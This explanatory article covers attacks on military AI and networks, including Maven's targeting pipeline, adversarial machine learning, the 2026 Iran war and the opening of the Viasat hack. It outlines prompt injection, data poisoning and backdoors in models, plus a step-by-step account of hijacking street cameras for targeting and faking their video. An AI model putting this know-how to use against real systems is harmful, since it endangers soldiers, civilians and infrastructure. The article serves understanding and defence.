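# Hacking and interference against military AI systems and networks in wartime

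## How military AI systems work and who attacks them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and plan operations. Most of it uses machine learning. For example, software can learn to recognise tanks from a large number of labelled pictures, without anyone writing out the rules. The result is a model, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To be useful to an army, a model also needs cameras and radars to supply it with data, radio and satellite links, data centres, screens, and people who act on what the screens show. An enemy can interfere with any of these. Some of the methods are as old as military radio, such as jamming (drowning out a signal) and spoofing (imitating it with a false one). Others are ordinary computer hacking. A newer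 group works only because the software learns from data and can learn the wrong thing from it.

Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data and recommend actions to a commander, who decides. Examples include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, defines such a system as one that takes in data of every kind, produces information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its knowledge with other authorised users, and exchanges data directly with older military systems.

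### Maven's function and scale

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone footage by machine. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and built the Maven Smart System, which shows intelligence feeds, detections, friendly forces and strike options on one map. The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An agreement of 1 October opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Officials told the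 same outlet that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

This growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign in Iran. CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cites 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure pace, not how many targets the system identified correctly, and Stanley has an interest in promoting the programme.

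On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. In a letter that Reuters saw and Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reported, Feinberg said he expected the change to take effect by the end of the fiscal year in September. Eight days before that deadline, Harper still described it as an instruction.

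The spread of Maven gives attackers more accounts to steal and more to gain from each one. It may also leave the military with fewer systems to fall back on. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

### From a drone's camera to a commander's decision

When a drone films a missile launcher, the footage enters the data pipeline, which carries data from sensors and other sources through storage and labelling to a model and its users.

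The drone's sensor is a camera, which turns light into a series of frames. The drone attaches the time and its own position, which are needed to aim at what the frames show. A radio or satellite link sends the footage to the ground, where servers store it with everything else the headquarters collects. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Many of those sources use their own formats, so software has to convert the data before anyone can compare it.

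The detection model then marks the region of the frame that resembles a launcher and assigns it a category. This model is a computer-vision program trained on labelled images, millions of them in Maven's case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Models of this type usually attach a confidence score as well, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a classifier can be wrong even when its score is high.

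In the next step, called fusion, the software combines the detection with other reports of the same place, such as a radar image, an intercepted radio call or a written intelligence summary. Large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, also help with this step. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time.

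The system displays a possible target in a yellow box and outlines friendly forces and no-strike locations in blue. The user can compare nearby aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that what each user sees depends on their role and clearance.

The last stage consists of several human decisions. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one Army corps made them in 2023, using satellite rather than drone images. Analysts accepted or rejected each detection, then checked it against lists and rules the commander had already approved. Accepted targets went to a workbench inside Maven for ranking, then to the Army's artillery-control software. In one exercise, the process ended with guns firing live rounds in Nevada and a B-52 dropping live bombs in North Carolina.

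According to that article, the developers used the analysts' acceptances and rejections to improve the next version of the model. This feedback makes the pipeline a loop, so anyone who can corrupt the last stage may in time corrupt the detection model as well.

### What an attacker can do at each stage

Security specialists classify harm to a computer system by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn what the system holds. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data or software without authorisation, so the output can be trusted. Availability means that users get timely and reliable service. Saltini (2024) applied all three to military AI in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*. The table applies them to the film of the launcher, and its entries are possibilities, not a list of incidents.

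| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Tap the camera and see what it sees | Disguise the launcher, or put out a decoy | Blind the camera or shoot down the drone |
| Link | Intercept the video | Insert old footage, or spoof the drone's position | Jam the signal |
| Storage | Copy the archive | Change times, places or labels | Erase the files, or cut the data centre's power |
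| Detection model | Copy the weights, or infer them from the model's answers | Show the model something it will misread, or alter its weights | Feed it inputs that take unusually long to process |
| Fusion | Learn which sources the headquarters relies on | Plant a report that confirms a false detection | Bury true reports under false ones |
| Display | Watch the map, friendly positions included | Move or delete a symbol | Lock users out |
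| Human decision | Read the target list and the orders | Approve or reject targets from a stolen account | Swamp the analysts with false detections |

Losses of availability are the easiest to notice. When a screen goes blank, staff know something is wrong and can fall back on telephones and paper if they still practise with them. A breach of confidentiality may leave no sign. Integrity attacks are the most worrying in a targeting system because the system keeps running but gives wrong results.

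False information is also harder to catch if it enters late in the chain. A decoy on the road has to pass every later check, and a radar image may expose it, but when an intruder moves a symbol on the final map, those checks are already over. Fusion therefore defends only against falsehoods that enter early and by one route. It can also make people careless. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will check less themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

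Operators have little time for checking. Probasco found that about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war, and that Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions evenly, each would have a little over a minute per decision.

### Attacks on what a model has learned

Some of the attacks in the table would work against any computer. Others work only against AI models, and the standard terms for these come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST.

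An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, a pattern on a launcher's roof could make a detector identify the launcher as a bus or miss it entirely. The attacker doesn't alter the model. Most of the work is in finding the pattern, which researchers treat as a mathematical optimisation problem.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants or alters training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants. Relabelling a few thousand pictures of launchers as lorries would be a crude way to do it.

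A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known case in which a model recognises stop signs correctly but mistakes one with a yellow square stuck on it for a speed-limit sign. Backdoors are hard to catch because ordinary test pictures lack the trigger. They are also hard to use, because an attacker who plants one through poisoned data must first reach the training data and later get the trigger in front of the camera.

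In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the outside document as one run of text. Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS describes a Maven tool that works on documents users upload, so a captured or intercepted file could conceivably carry such instructions. How well Maven resists prompt injection is not public.

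Model extraction means reconstructing a model's design or weights, often by sending it many queries and studying the outputs. This is a breach of confidentiality, and its main military value is that an attacker can privately test disguises on the copy until one works.

No defence against these attacks has the kind of proof that cryptographers can sometimes give for a cipher. Vassilev and colleagues describe most remedies as empirical, meaning that engineers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Models also fail without an attacker. Soldiers told Probasco that Maven's detections got worse when the weather changed, and developers had to adjust the algorithm. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of an attack, so an attacker can more easily go unnoticed.

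### Ordinary hacking and how it reaches the model

Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional cyberattacks out of their taxonomy. A stolen password or an unpatched server gives an intruder the same access whether the machine runs a target detector or payroll software. An attack on what the model has learned is different because it can make the model misread the road while every computer runs as its owners intended.

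Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, argue that conventional hacking is often a more practical way to achieve the same effects as the mathematical attacks described in academic papers. Many of those attacks depend on calculating how each small change to an input shifts the model's output. That takes detailed knowledge of the model, and the results may fail outside the laboratory. Someone who has broken into the server can instead edit the model's weights, add a delay, or flood the output with false detections.

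Break-ins can also give attackers the access they need for subtler attacks. An intruder who can read the model's files can copy the weights and use full knowledge of the model to compute an evasion pattern. An intruder who can write to the training archive can poison the data, and one who can replace the finished model file can insert a backdoor. Model integrity, which means that a model's weights, code and behaviour are those its operator approved, therefore depends a good deal on passwords, file permissions and software updates.

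Attackers can also compromise the software that developers download. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package named "torchtriton" to the main public library of Python software. Test releases of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, relied on a genuine component of the same name, but the standard installation program installed the public copy instead. The malicious package collected usernames, system files and the contents of developers' home directories. Models can carry malware too. Smith and Ingram describe the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A common file format allowed hidden code to run as soon as someone loaded the model. Neither case involved a weapon, but military developers who use the same tools face the same risk.

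Their argument explicitly assumes cyber access. For a system on classified networks, gaining that access is most of the work, so Saltini's claim that breaking AI systems takes little expertise or money seems hasty. The claim holds for a poorly guarded server, and perhaps for physical evasion, which requires no login, but it does not obviously hold for Maven's internal systems. Until October, the Marine Corps's licence confined Maven to the military's secret-level network. The new licence covers any applicable network, which is convenient for users but gives defenders more entry points to watch.

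### Who attacks, and what they want

Military cyber units want effects that help an operation, such as a link that fails during an assault or a map that hides a column. They care about timing, and they compete with simpler methods, since a missile can also put a data centre out of service. Intelligence services usually want to keep reading a system's data for years. Access to a working Maven would show them what American commanders know and plan to strike, so they may have good reason to leave intact a system that their own military would like to disable. Saltini names Russia, China and North Korea as states with active cyber programmes, and attributes mainly espionage and financial crime to North Korea.

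Hacktivists, hackers who act for a declared cause, want attention and a part in the fight. They gain from announcing a breach even if it achieved little, so their claims need checking. Some groups are proxies that a state directs, pays or merely tolerates, which lets the state deny involvement. Criminals want money. They can hold a contractor's files to ransom or sell stolen logins, which can end up with an army.

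States outside the fighting also have an interest in these systems. Some may pass what they learn to a belligerent. Others may want to see how an AI-assisted military performs under fire before they face one or buy the same systems.

Suppliers are an unusual case because the armed forces give them access. At least 21 private software and AI companies helped develop the version of Maven that Probasco studied, and her interviewees suggested the number might be as high as 70. Nearly all such firms want to be paid and to keep the contract. But attackers can hack a supplier to reach military systems, and a supplier can also withdraw a product, limit its use, or come under suspicion of something worse. In 2026, during a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, whose Claude model had powered Maven's language tools, a supply-chain risk.

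Insiders already have an account, so they don't need to break in, which is where most outsiders fail. They may act for money, out of grievance or conviction, or because they are being blackmailed. With more than 100,000 users, at least one will probably try, but restricting access by role reduces what any one of them can do.

### Harassment and the single decisive attack

A single attack on military AI could blind an army. An attacker might spend months inside a network and then, as a ground offensive begins, release a wiper, malicious software that erases data or firmware to make devices unusable. Such an attack is expensive and mostly works once, since the victim will find and fix the vulnerability. The attacker also loses whatever intelligence the access was providing.

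Harassment is repeated low-level interference, such as phishing or flooding a site with traffic, that takes up a defender's time and attention. It can work even if no single attempt succeeds, because the staff hours, password resets and false alarms add up. A headquarters that comes to doubt a feed may also switch it off, which deprives it of the feed even though the attacker never broke it.

A decision-support system could make harassment more effective. Twenty people doing the work of two thousand can spare few colleagues to check whether a burst of odd detections is an attack, a software fault or the weather. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly argue that pressure to cut people and time from decisions could leave armed forces less resilient if the system fails. Harassment can also hide a more serious attack, because a security team busy with a flooded website may miss an intruder logging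 in elsewhere.

Readers of attack reports can judge a decisive attack by its effect at a particular moment, but judging harassment requires knowing how much disruption it caused over weeks, a figure that defenders seldom publish.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about interference with military AI differ enormously in how well anyone has established them, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

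"Shown in war" means that the interference happened during an armed conflict and that others can examine the evidence, such as recovered malware, signal measurements, or a technically detailed admission by the victim. "Shown in a test" means that researchers or soldiers produced the effect under conditions they chose. A test can prove that an attack is possible, but how well the result applies to a battlefield depends on conditions such as whose model was used, how much the attacker knew, and whether the camera was on a bench or on a drone in haze. "Alleged" means that someone asserts it without publishing evidence that others can check. This category includes hackers' boasts. It also includes accusations by governments, which may be true and may rest on secret intelligence.

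One incident can carry several grades. Investigators may establish that malware disabled a network, while its effect on the fighting is only claimed and the culprit is disputed. The first two grades are also easy to confuse. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning have succeeded "under real-world conditions", but they are not describing combat. Saltini judges that adversaries are probably already working against military AI, but names no incident, so the judgement does not qualify even as an allegation. CSIS's long account of Maven mentions no attack on it either, but this is weak evidence of safety because the victim would have every reason to classify one.

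## The 2026 Iran war: hacked cameras, false navigation signals and damaged data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. American planners had the Maven AI system from the first day, and Israel reportedly used AI to track Iran's leaders, so Iran had a strong motive to interfere with such systems. The publicly known interference, which came from all sides, hit cameras, radio signals, networks and buildings. As of early October 2026, no public report described an attack that altered a military AI model's weights, code or training data.

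### The American and Israeli attack on Iran's networks

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the official account about 57 hours into the campaign (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). He called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers" and described them as "disrupting and degrading and blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond". He said their operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks and continued during the bombing.

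An air-defence network, like a targeting system, depends on sensors, links and a headquarters that combines the sensors' reports. An attacker can disrupt it without tampering with the headquarters' software. If a radar's reports stop arriving, the headquarters works from outdated information and the missile crews wait for orders.

Caine did not name the networks or methods involved. His term, "non-kinetic effects", could mean breaking into computers, jamming radio links or interfering with satellites. He also had an obvious interest in describing a success. The operations may have surprised Iran and caused some hours of confusion, but they did not stop it from responding. Caine said in the same briefing that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles. Bombs were also falling on command posts during the operations, so an outsider can't tell how much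 of the confusion came from hacking.

Measurements from outside Iran showed its internet connectivity falling to between 1 and 4 per cent of its normal level for more than 60 hours. Early accounts blamed strikes on data centres together with a cyberattack that some Israeli sources called the largest in history. But Iran's government has cut off the internet in earlier crises, and from abroad a shutdown looks much the same as an attack. Military radars also usually have their own links, so the collapse of civilian traffic is weak evidence for what Caine said about sensors.

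The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 March that Israel had also hacked BadeSaba, an Iranian prayer app with more than five million downloads. Its users received notifications in Persian urging soldiers to lay down their weapons or change sides. An app's publisher can send a notification to every phone with the app, so an intruder who controls the publisher's account doesn't need to break into any of the phones. Hackers also put speeches by Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu on at least two channels of Iran's state broadcaster. Many people saw these messages, so there is little doubt that the break-ins happened, but it is not known whether any soldier deserted because of them.

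### Tehran's traffic cameras

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had prepared for the killing by hacking Tehran's traffic cameras. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and said Israel had gained access years earlier, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*.

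Nearly every traffic camera in Tehran was sending encrypted images to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel, according to a report retold in The JC's *Israel spent years hacking nearly every traffic camera in Tehran*. The useful people to watch were bodyguards and drivers, who are less careful than the people they protect. *FT*, Bereziuk's summary for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, adds that one camera showed where the guards liked to park their own cars. Israeli officers then built files on the guards' addresses, duty hours, routes to work and usual assignments. There was so much data that Israel relied on AI and other algorithms to analyse it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to track Khamenei*.

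On the day, Israel reportedly disrupted parts of several phone masts near Khamenei's compound, so that his guards' phones would seem busy to anyone calling to warn them. If so, Israel attacked the phone network for only a few minutes, after monitoring another network for years.

This account remains an allegation because nobody has published logs, malware or images that would let others check it. The anonymous sources may have wanted to make Israeli intelligence look all-seeing. But the account is detailed, and it fits what Caine said on the record. He said the campaign opened in daylight because of a "trigger event" that Israeli forces carried out with help from American intelligence, though he didn't mention cameras.

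### Iran's search for cameras abroad

There is better technical evidence of Iranian hacking. Check Point, an Israeli security company, tracks servers that it attributes to Iranian hackers. From 28 February it saw a jump in attempts from those servers to break into internet-connected cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the Emirates and Cyprus, and from 1 March in parts of Lebanon. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) lists five vulnerabilities that the hackers looked for, all in products from the Chinese makers Hikvision and Dahua. The oldest dates from 2017, and the makers had issued patches for all five, so the hackers were relying on owners who hadn't installed them.

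According to Check Point, Iran wanted the cameras for battle damage assessment, which means finding out what a strike hit. The countries where it tried to hack cameras match those that Iranian missiles threatened, and an earlier wave of attempts on 14 and 15 January coincided with Iran closing its airspace, when it reportedly expected an American strike. In June 2025, Iran had already reportedly taken control of a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel just before a ballistic missile hit the building.

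The evidence for the attempts is fairly good, although it depends on Check Point having identified the servers correctly. The evidence for what followed is weaker. Check Point counted attempts but did not say how many cameras Iran got into, and the link to missile operations is an inference from timing and place. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recalls a similar case from 2025, when more than 20 agencies warned that Russian state hackers were breaking into cameras at logistics and technology companies.

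### How a street camera becomes a targeting sensor

A traffic camera is valuable because of its position, even though it has no military purpose and its picture is often poor. It may look at a gate or a junction that a drone could not safely watch for a week. Its footage would reach a targeting system roughly as follows.

1. **Finding the camera.** Many cameras have a web page for remote viewing. Automated tools scan ranges of internet addresses for the pages of particular models.
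2. **Getting in.** The intruder tries the factory password or a known flaw. One Dahua flaw on Check Point's list lets a visitor skip the login, and one of the Hikvision flaws lets a visitor run commands on the device.
3. **Working out where it points.** An internet address gives only a rough location. Analysts match buildings and road markings in the picture to satellite images. If the ground is flat, eight numbers describe how points in the picture correspond to points on the map. Each landmark that the analyst finds in both supplies two equations, so four landmarks are enough, provided no three of them lie on one line. After that, software can turn the spot where a car's wheels touch the road into map coordinates.
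4. **Copying the video out.** The camera, or another machine on its network, sends a copy to the intruder's server. The intruder also has to correct the camera's clock, because a sighting with the wrong time can't be matched with anything else.
5. **Detecting and tracking.** A vision model marks people and vehicles. A second program reads number plates, or compares shape and colour, to recognise the same car at the next camera. After some weeks the record shows which cars arrive together and when.
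6. **Combining and deciding.** The sightings join phone records, intercepted calls and informants' reports in the fusion stage of the data pipeline. A person then decides whether they add up to a target.
7. **Looking again.** After a strike the same camera may show what the missile hit. If it landed 300 metres north of the aim point, the attacker can correct the next one without waiting for a satellite to pass.

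Machine learning matters mostly at the fifth step. A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of video a day, which would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. Intelligence services have long followed drivers, but they need software to follow all of them at once for years.

An owner who discovers the intrusion can shut it down or leave it open and send the intruder false video. The simplest method is to replay a recording, so that the intruder sees old footage of an empty car park while a convoy leaves. A more careful owner would split the signal at the recorder or the network gateway, sending the real video to the traffic police and an edited version to the intruder. The owner could erase one car, add another, or shift the timestamps by ten minutes so that the intruder misjudges a guard's routine. Without altering any video, the owner could also send out the usual cars with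 nobody important in them, which would mislead an intruder watching any camera on the street. After a missile strike, a picture of an undamaged building might persuade the attacker to waste a second missile on it, and a false crater might cause the next shot to miss.

This is hard to do. The owner has to know which cameras the intruder can see, because a car missing from one view but visible in the next would reveal the deception. Shadows and rain have to match too. Data from the guards' phones must also agree with the footage, or the fusion stage will reveal a contradiction. A vision model may be easier to fool than a person, because a replayed recording shows real cars and nothing prompts the model to check whether the footage is a week old. There is no public evidence that either side tried any of this in the war, so it remains a possibility.

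### Hacktivists, Stryker and the blackout

By 2 March more than 60 hacktivist groups had claimed attacks, most of them on Iran's behalf. Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, said it had compromised Israeli energy firms and Jordanian fuel systems. Others flooded websites with traffic, defaced pages or sent phishing messages. The count is based on the groups' own announcements, not confirmed breaches. The attacks that did happen were consistent with harassment, and nothing in the claims suggests that a military AI system was affected.

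Iran's state hackers were less visible at first. Analysts, including those at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed this to the internet blackout and to the deaths and disorder in Iran's leadership. A complicated operation needs someone to approve it, pick the target and pass on stolen material, which is difficult when phones fail and commanders are dead or in hiding. Activity therefore shifted to supporters abroad.

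The blackout probably hindered improvised, supervised operations much more than automated ones that Iran had prepared in advance. Attempts to hack cameras surged on the day the blackout began. They came through commercial VPN services and rented servers, and a scanning program on a rented server keeps running when its owner loses the internet. Some operators may also have been outside Iran, and a connection at 1 to 4 per cent of normal could still be enough for a government that reserves it for itself.

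NBC News reported on 12 March that Iran appeared to be behind a significant cyberattack on Stryker, an American medical-equipment company, the first on a US company since the war began. In late July hackers hit about 36 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and a preliminary American report pointed to Iran. Four cities confirmed that they were affected but found no harm to their drinking water. By 1 August The New York Times was reporting evidence of Iranian attacks on water systems in at least seven states. These targets suggest that Iran, or people acting for it, looked for poorly defended civilian systems in America. It is not publicly known whether they also tried and failed to hack well-defended military systems.

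### Ships at an airport

Within 24 hours of the first strikes, interference with satellite navigation had affected more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* by Windward, a company that tracks shipping with AI. Windward's maps showed tugs at Al Hamra airport in the Emirates, other vessels at the Barakah nuclear power plant, and hundreds moving in circles on the water. One very large tanker waiting off Qatar appeared in six areas in a day.

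Windward calls all of this jamming, but a jammed receiver normally loses its position altogether. Making a tug appear to be on a runway requires spoofing. Navigation satellites broadcast timed signals, and a receiver calculates its position from the differences in their arrival times. The signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter on the coast can overpower them with imitations whose timing gives a false position.

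The error then spreads through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio on most large ships that broadcasts the ship's identity and the position given by its satellite receiver. Nearby ships and coastal stations pick up the false position and plot it. "It's just chaos on your electronic chart display," Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). An experienced crew can still check by looking outside, but software that monitors the whole Gulf remotely can't, and it depends heavily on AIS.

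Windward reported that false positions put some ships in Iranian ports, which can set off sanctions alerts at banks and insurers that screen ships by their tracks. Military software that fuses AIS with other sources would receive the same false positions. It could easily reject one that put a tanker on an airfield, but might accept one that was two kilometres off. Radar and satellite images are the obvious checks on AIS positions. No public report shows that the Gulf interference misled a military system.

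The number of ships affected is a little uncertain. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* gives more than 1,650 on 7 March, but a later Windward page gives "more than 1,100" for the entire first quarter. These figures are inconsistent unless the company changed how it counts. By either count the interference was widespread, and it had been common in the Gulf before the war.

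The effect of navigation interference on trade is harder to isolate. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, reported a near-total pause in routine traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Its advisory of 7 March, JMIC (2026), lists 98 cargo ships passing on 28 February and four on 6 March. These counts include only ships with AIS switched on, and some tankers were crossing with it off. Missiles were also hitting ships and insurers were raising their prices, so false positions were one deterrent among several.

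Neither Windward nor JMIC named a culprit. Both sides had a motive, because armed forces commonly jam and spoof navigation signals to disrupt drones and guided weapons. The interference may not have been aimed at the ships.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its data centres in the Emirates on 1 March, causing "sparks and fire", wording that 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* recorded at the time. In a statement on 2 March, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), Amazon said that drones had directly hit two facilities in the Emirates and that another had damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, by coming down close to it. Fire, power cuts and water from the firefighting added to the damage. For the opening strikes, Amazon's statement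 is a better source than the later accounts that placed three damaged centres in the Emirates.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents computers and storage to other businesses. It divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that a fire in one zone leaves the others running. The Emirates region has three zones, and the strikes badly impaired two of them at once. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure of the usual redundancy to this simultaneous damage. Many databases, for example, accept a change only when most of their copies confirm it, which is impossible when two of three copies are gone. Some services in the undamaged third zone also suffered because they relied on the other two.

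Customers had trouble with Amazon services including EC2 (rented computers), S3 (file storage) and DynamoDB (a database). By 3 March at least 25 services were disrupted and 34 degraded. The apps that stopped working included Careem (ride-hailing), Talabat (food delivery), and Alaan, Sarwa and Hubpay (finance), according to EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet whose own site went down. Some banking operations also failed.

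Iran struck again on 1 April, hitting an Amazon facility in Bahrain, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). That month Amazon lost a second zone in its Bahrain region, which took the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, published during a truce, reported that the company had suspended relevant billing in the Emirates and expected repairs to take several months.

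After fighting resumed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced in July that they had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of the Bahrain centre, this time with missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. Amazon had long since moved its customers elsewhere, leaving little to disrupt, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* found no effect on its services.

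On 15 September, Amazon said that it had exhausted every option and could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel as *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. For customers without a copy elsewhere, the drone strikes had the same effect as a wiper, malware that erases data, and also wrecked the machines. Most customers had left in time because Amazon had told them to move after the first strikes. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) says the next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.

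### Whether the buildings held military work

Iran's Fars news agency said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the Bahrain facility to "identify the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". This reason is strange, because striking a facility reveals very little about who its customers are.

Iran's suspicion that the American military used the data centres had some basis. The military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence functions, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim. But a contract with Amazon doesn't show which buildings the military uses, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public information that any armed force used the ones Iran hit. American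 rules require cloud companies to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. The Just Security article, by writers on the law of war, considers it unlikely that a commercial Gulf data centre held classified data. It suggests that any military use was more likely to be running AI than storing files, because a nearby computer answers faster. The article presents this as informed speculation, and the documented harm was to civilians.

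Legality depends on the same missing fact. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An attacker has to establish this beforehand, so it can't lawfully strike a building to find out what the building is used for. If an army rents a few racks in a data centre, the whole building becomes a military objective under the view that Just Security ascribes to the United States and Israel, and the attacker doesn't have to weigh harm to a bank's servers on the next floor. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still count harm to the civilian parts and take feasible steps to reduce it. Under either view, an army that shares a building with banks and delivery companies puts them at risk, and they may never know it is there.

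A military that relies on a commercial cloud can also lose access if the supplier cuts it off, even when the data centres are undamaged. Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in the autumn of 2025. For the users, the effect resembled an outage.

### Moving the computers nearer the front

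Armed forces had already been moving computers closer to where they use them, mainly to save time. The strikes gave them a second reason, which is to avoid relying on a few large buildings. Palantir has begun to deploy shipping containers filled with Nvidia hardware that can run near the front, according to TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. There is no public information on how many of these containers American forces have, or whether any took over work from the Gulf. Civilian planners are considering similar changes. Reuters reported in September that the Emirates was revising plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings.

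The TechRadar article is an interview with Andreas Hellander. Although his company, Scaleout, sells software for this kind of system, he is quite open about the software's limits. When a site loses its link, it keeps running the last approved version of its model and stores its detections until the link returns. A drone that loses its link follows rules its operators set in advance, and may finish a limited task, hold, return or land. Hellander doesn't want the drone to retrain itself in flight, because nobody could then vouch for what it had learned.

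A cut-off site still has data from its own sensors, but it stops receiving everyone else's reports. Hellander warns that targeting from partial or outdated information is risky, so he prefers central coordination while the links work and a narrow set of local tasks when they fail. Power is also a difficulty, because processors on a drone draw on the same battery as its motors and radio, and a container needs a generator and fuel.

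Dispersal also makes the model easier to steal, because a container close to the fighting holds a working copy and is easier to capture than a data centre in Virginia. Hellander's design lets sites improve a shared model by exchanging updates to it rather than raw footage. This keeps secret video off the network, but a captured or hacked site could send a harmful update to all the others, so he says the updates also need checking.

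## Satellite links in Ukraine: the Viasat attack and control of Starlink

Even with computers nearer the front, units still need links to each other, and in Ukraine satellites carry much of that traffic. Hackers disabled part of one satellite network on the morning Russia invaded, 24 February 2022. Ukraine then came to rely on Starlink, which is hard to jam. But SpaceX, the American company that owns Starlink, can restrict the service, and in October 2026 a sudden speed limit made Ukrainian drones lose their connections and crash.

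### How the attackers reached the modems

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband in Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat bought the business in April 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the previous owner, still ran the ground network from Italy. Each customer has a dish and a modem. The operator maintains all the modems remotely through a management network, which saves sending out technicians but lets an intruder in that network reach thousands of modems at once.

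Late in the afternoon of 23 February, attackers began trying to log in to a VPN that administrators used to connect securely to a management centre in Turin. They got in after several failed attempts, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which covered a 2023 talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca. They reached servers that showed how many modems were online and, a few hours later, a server that delivered software updates to the modems.

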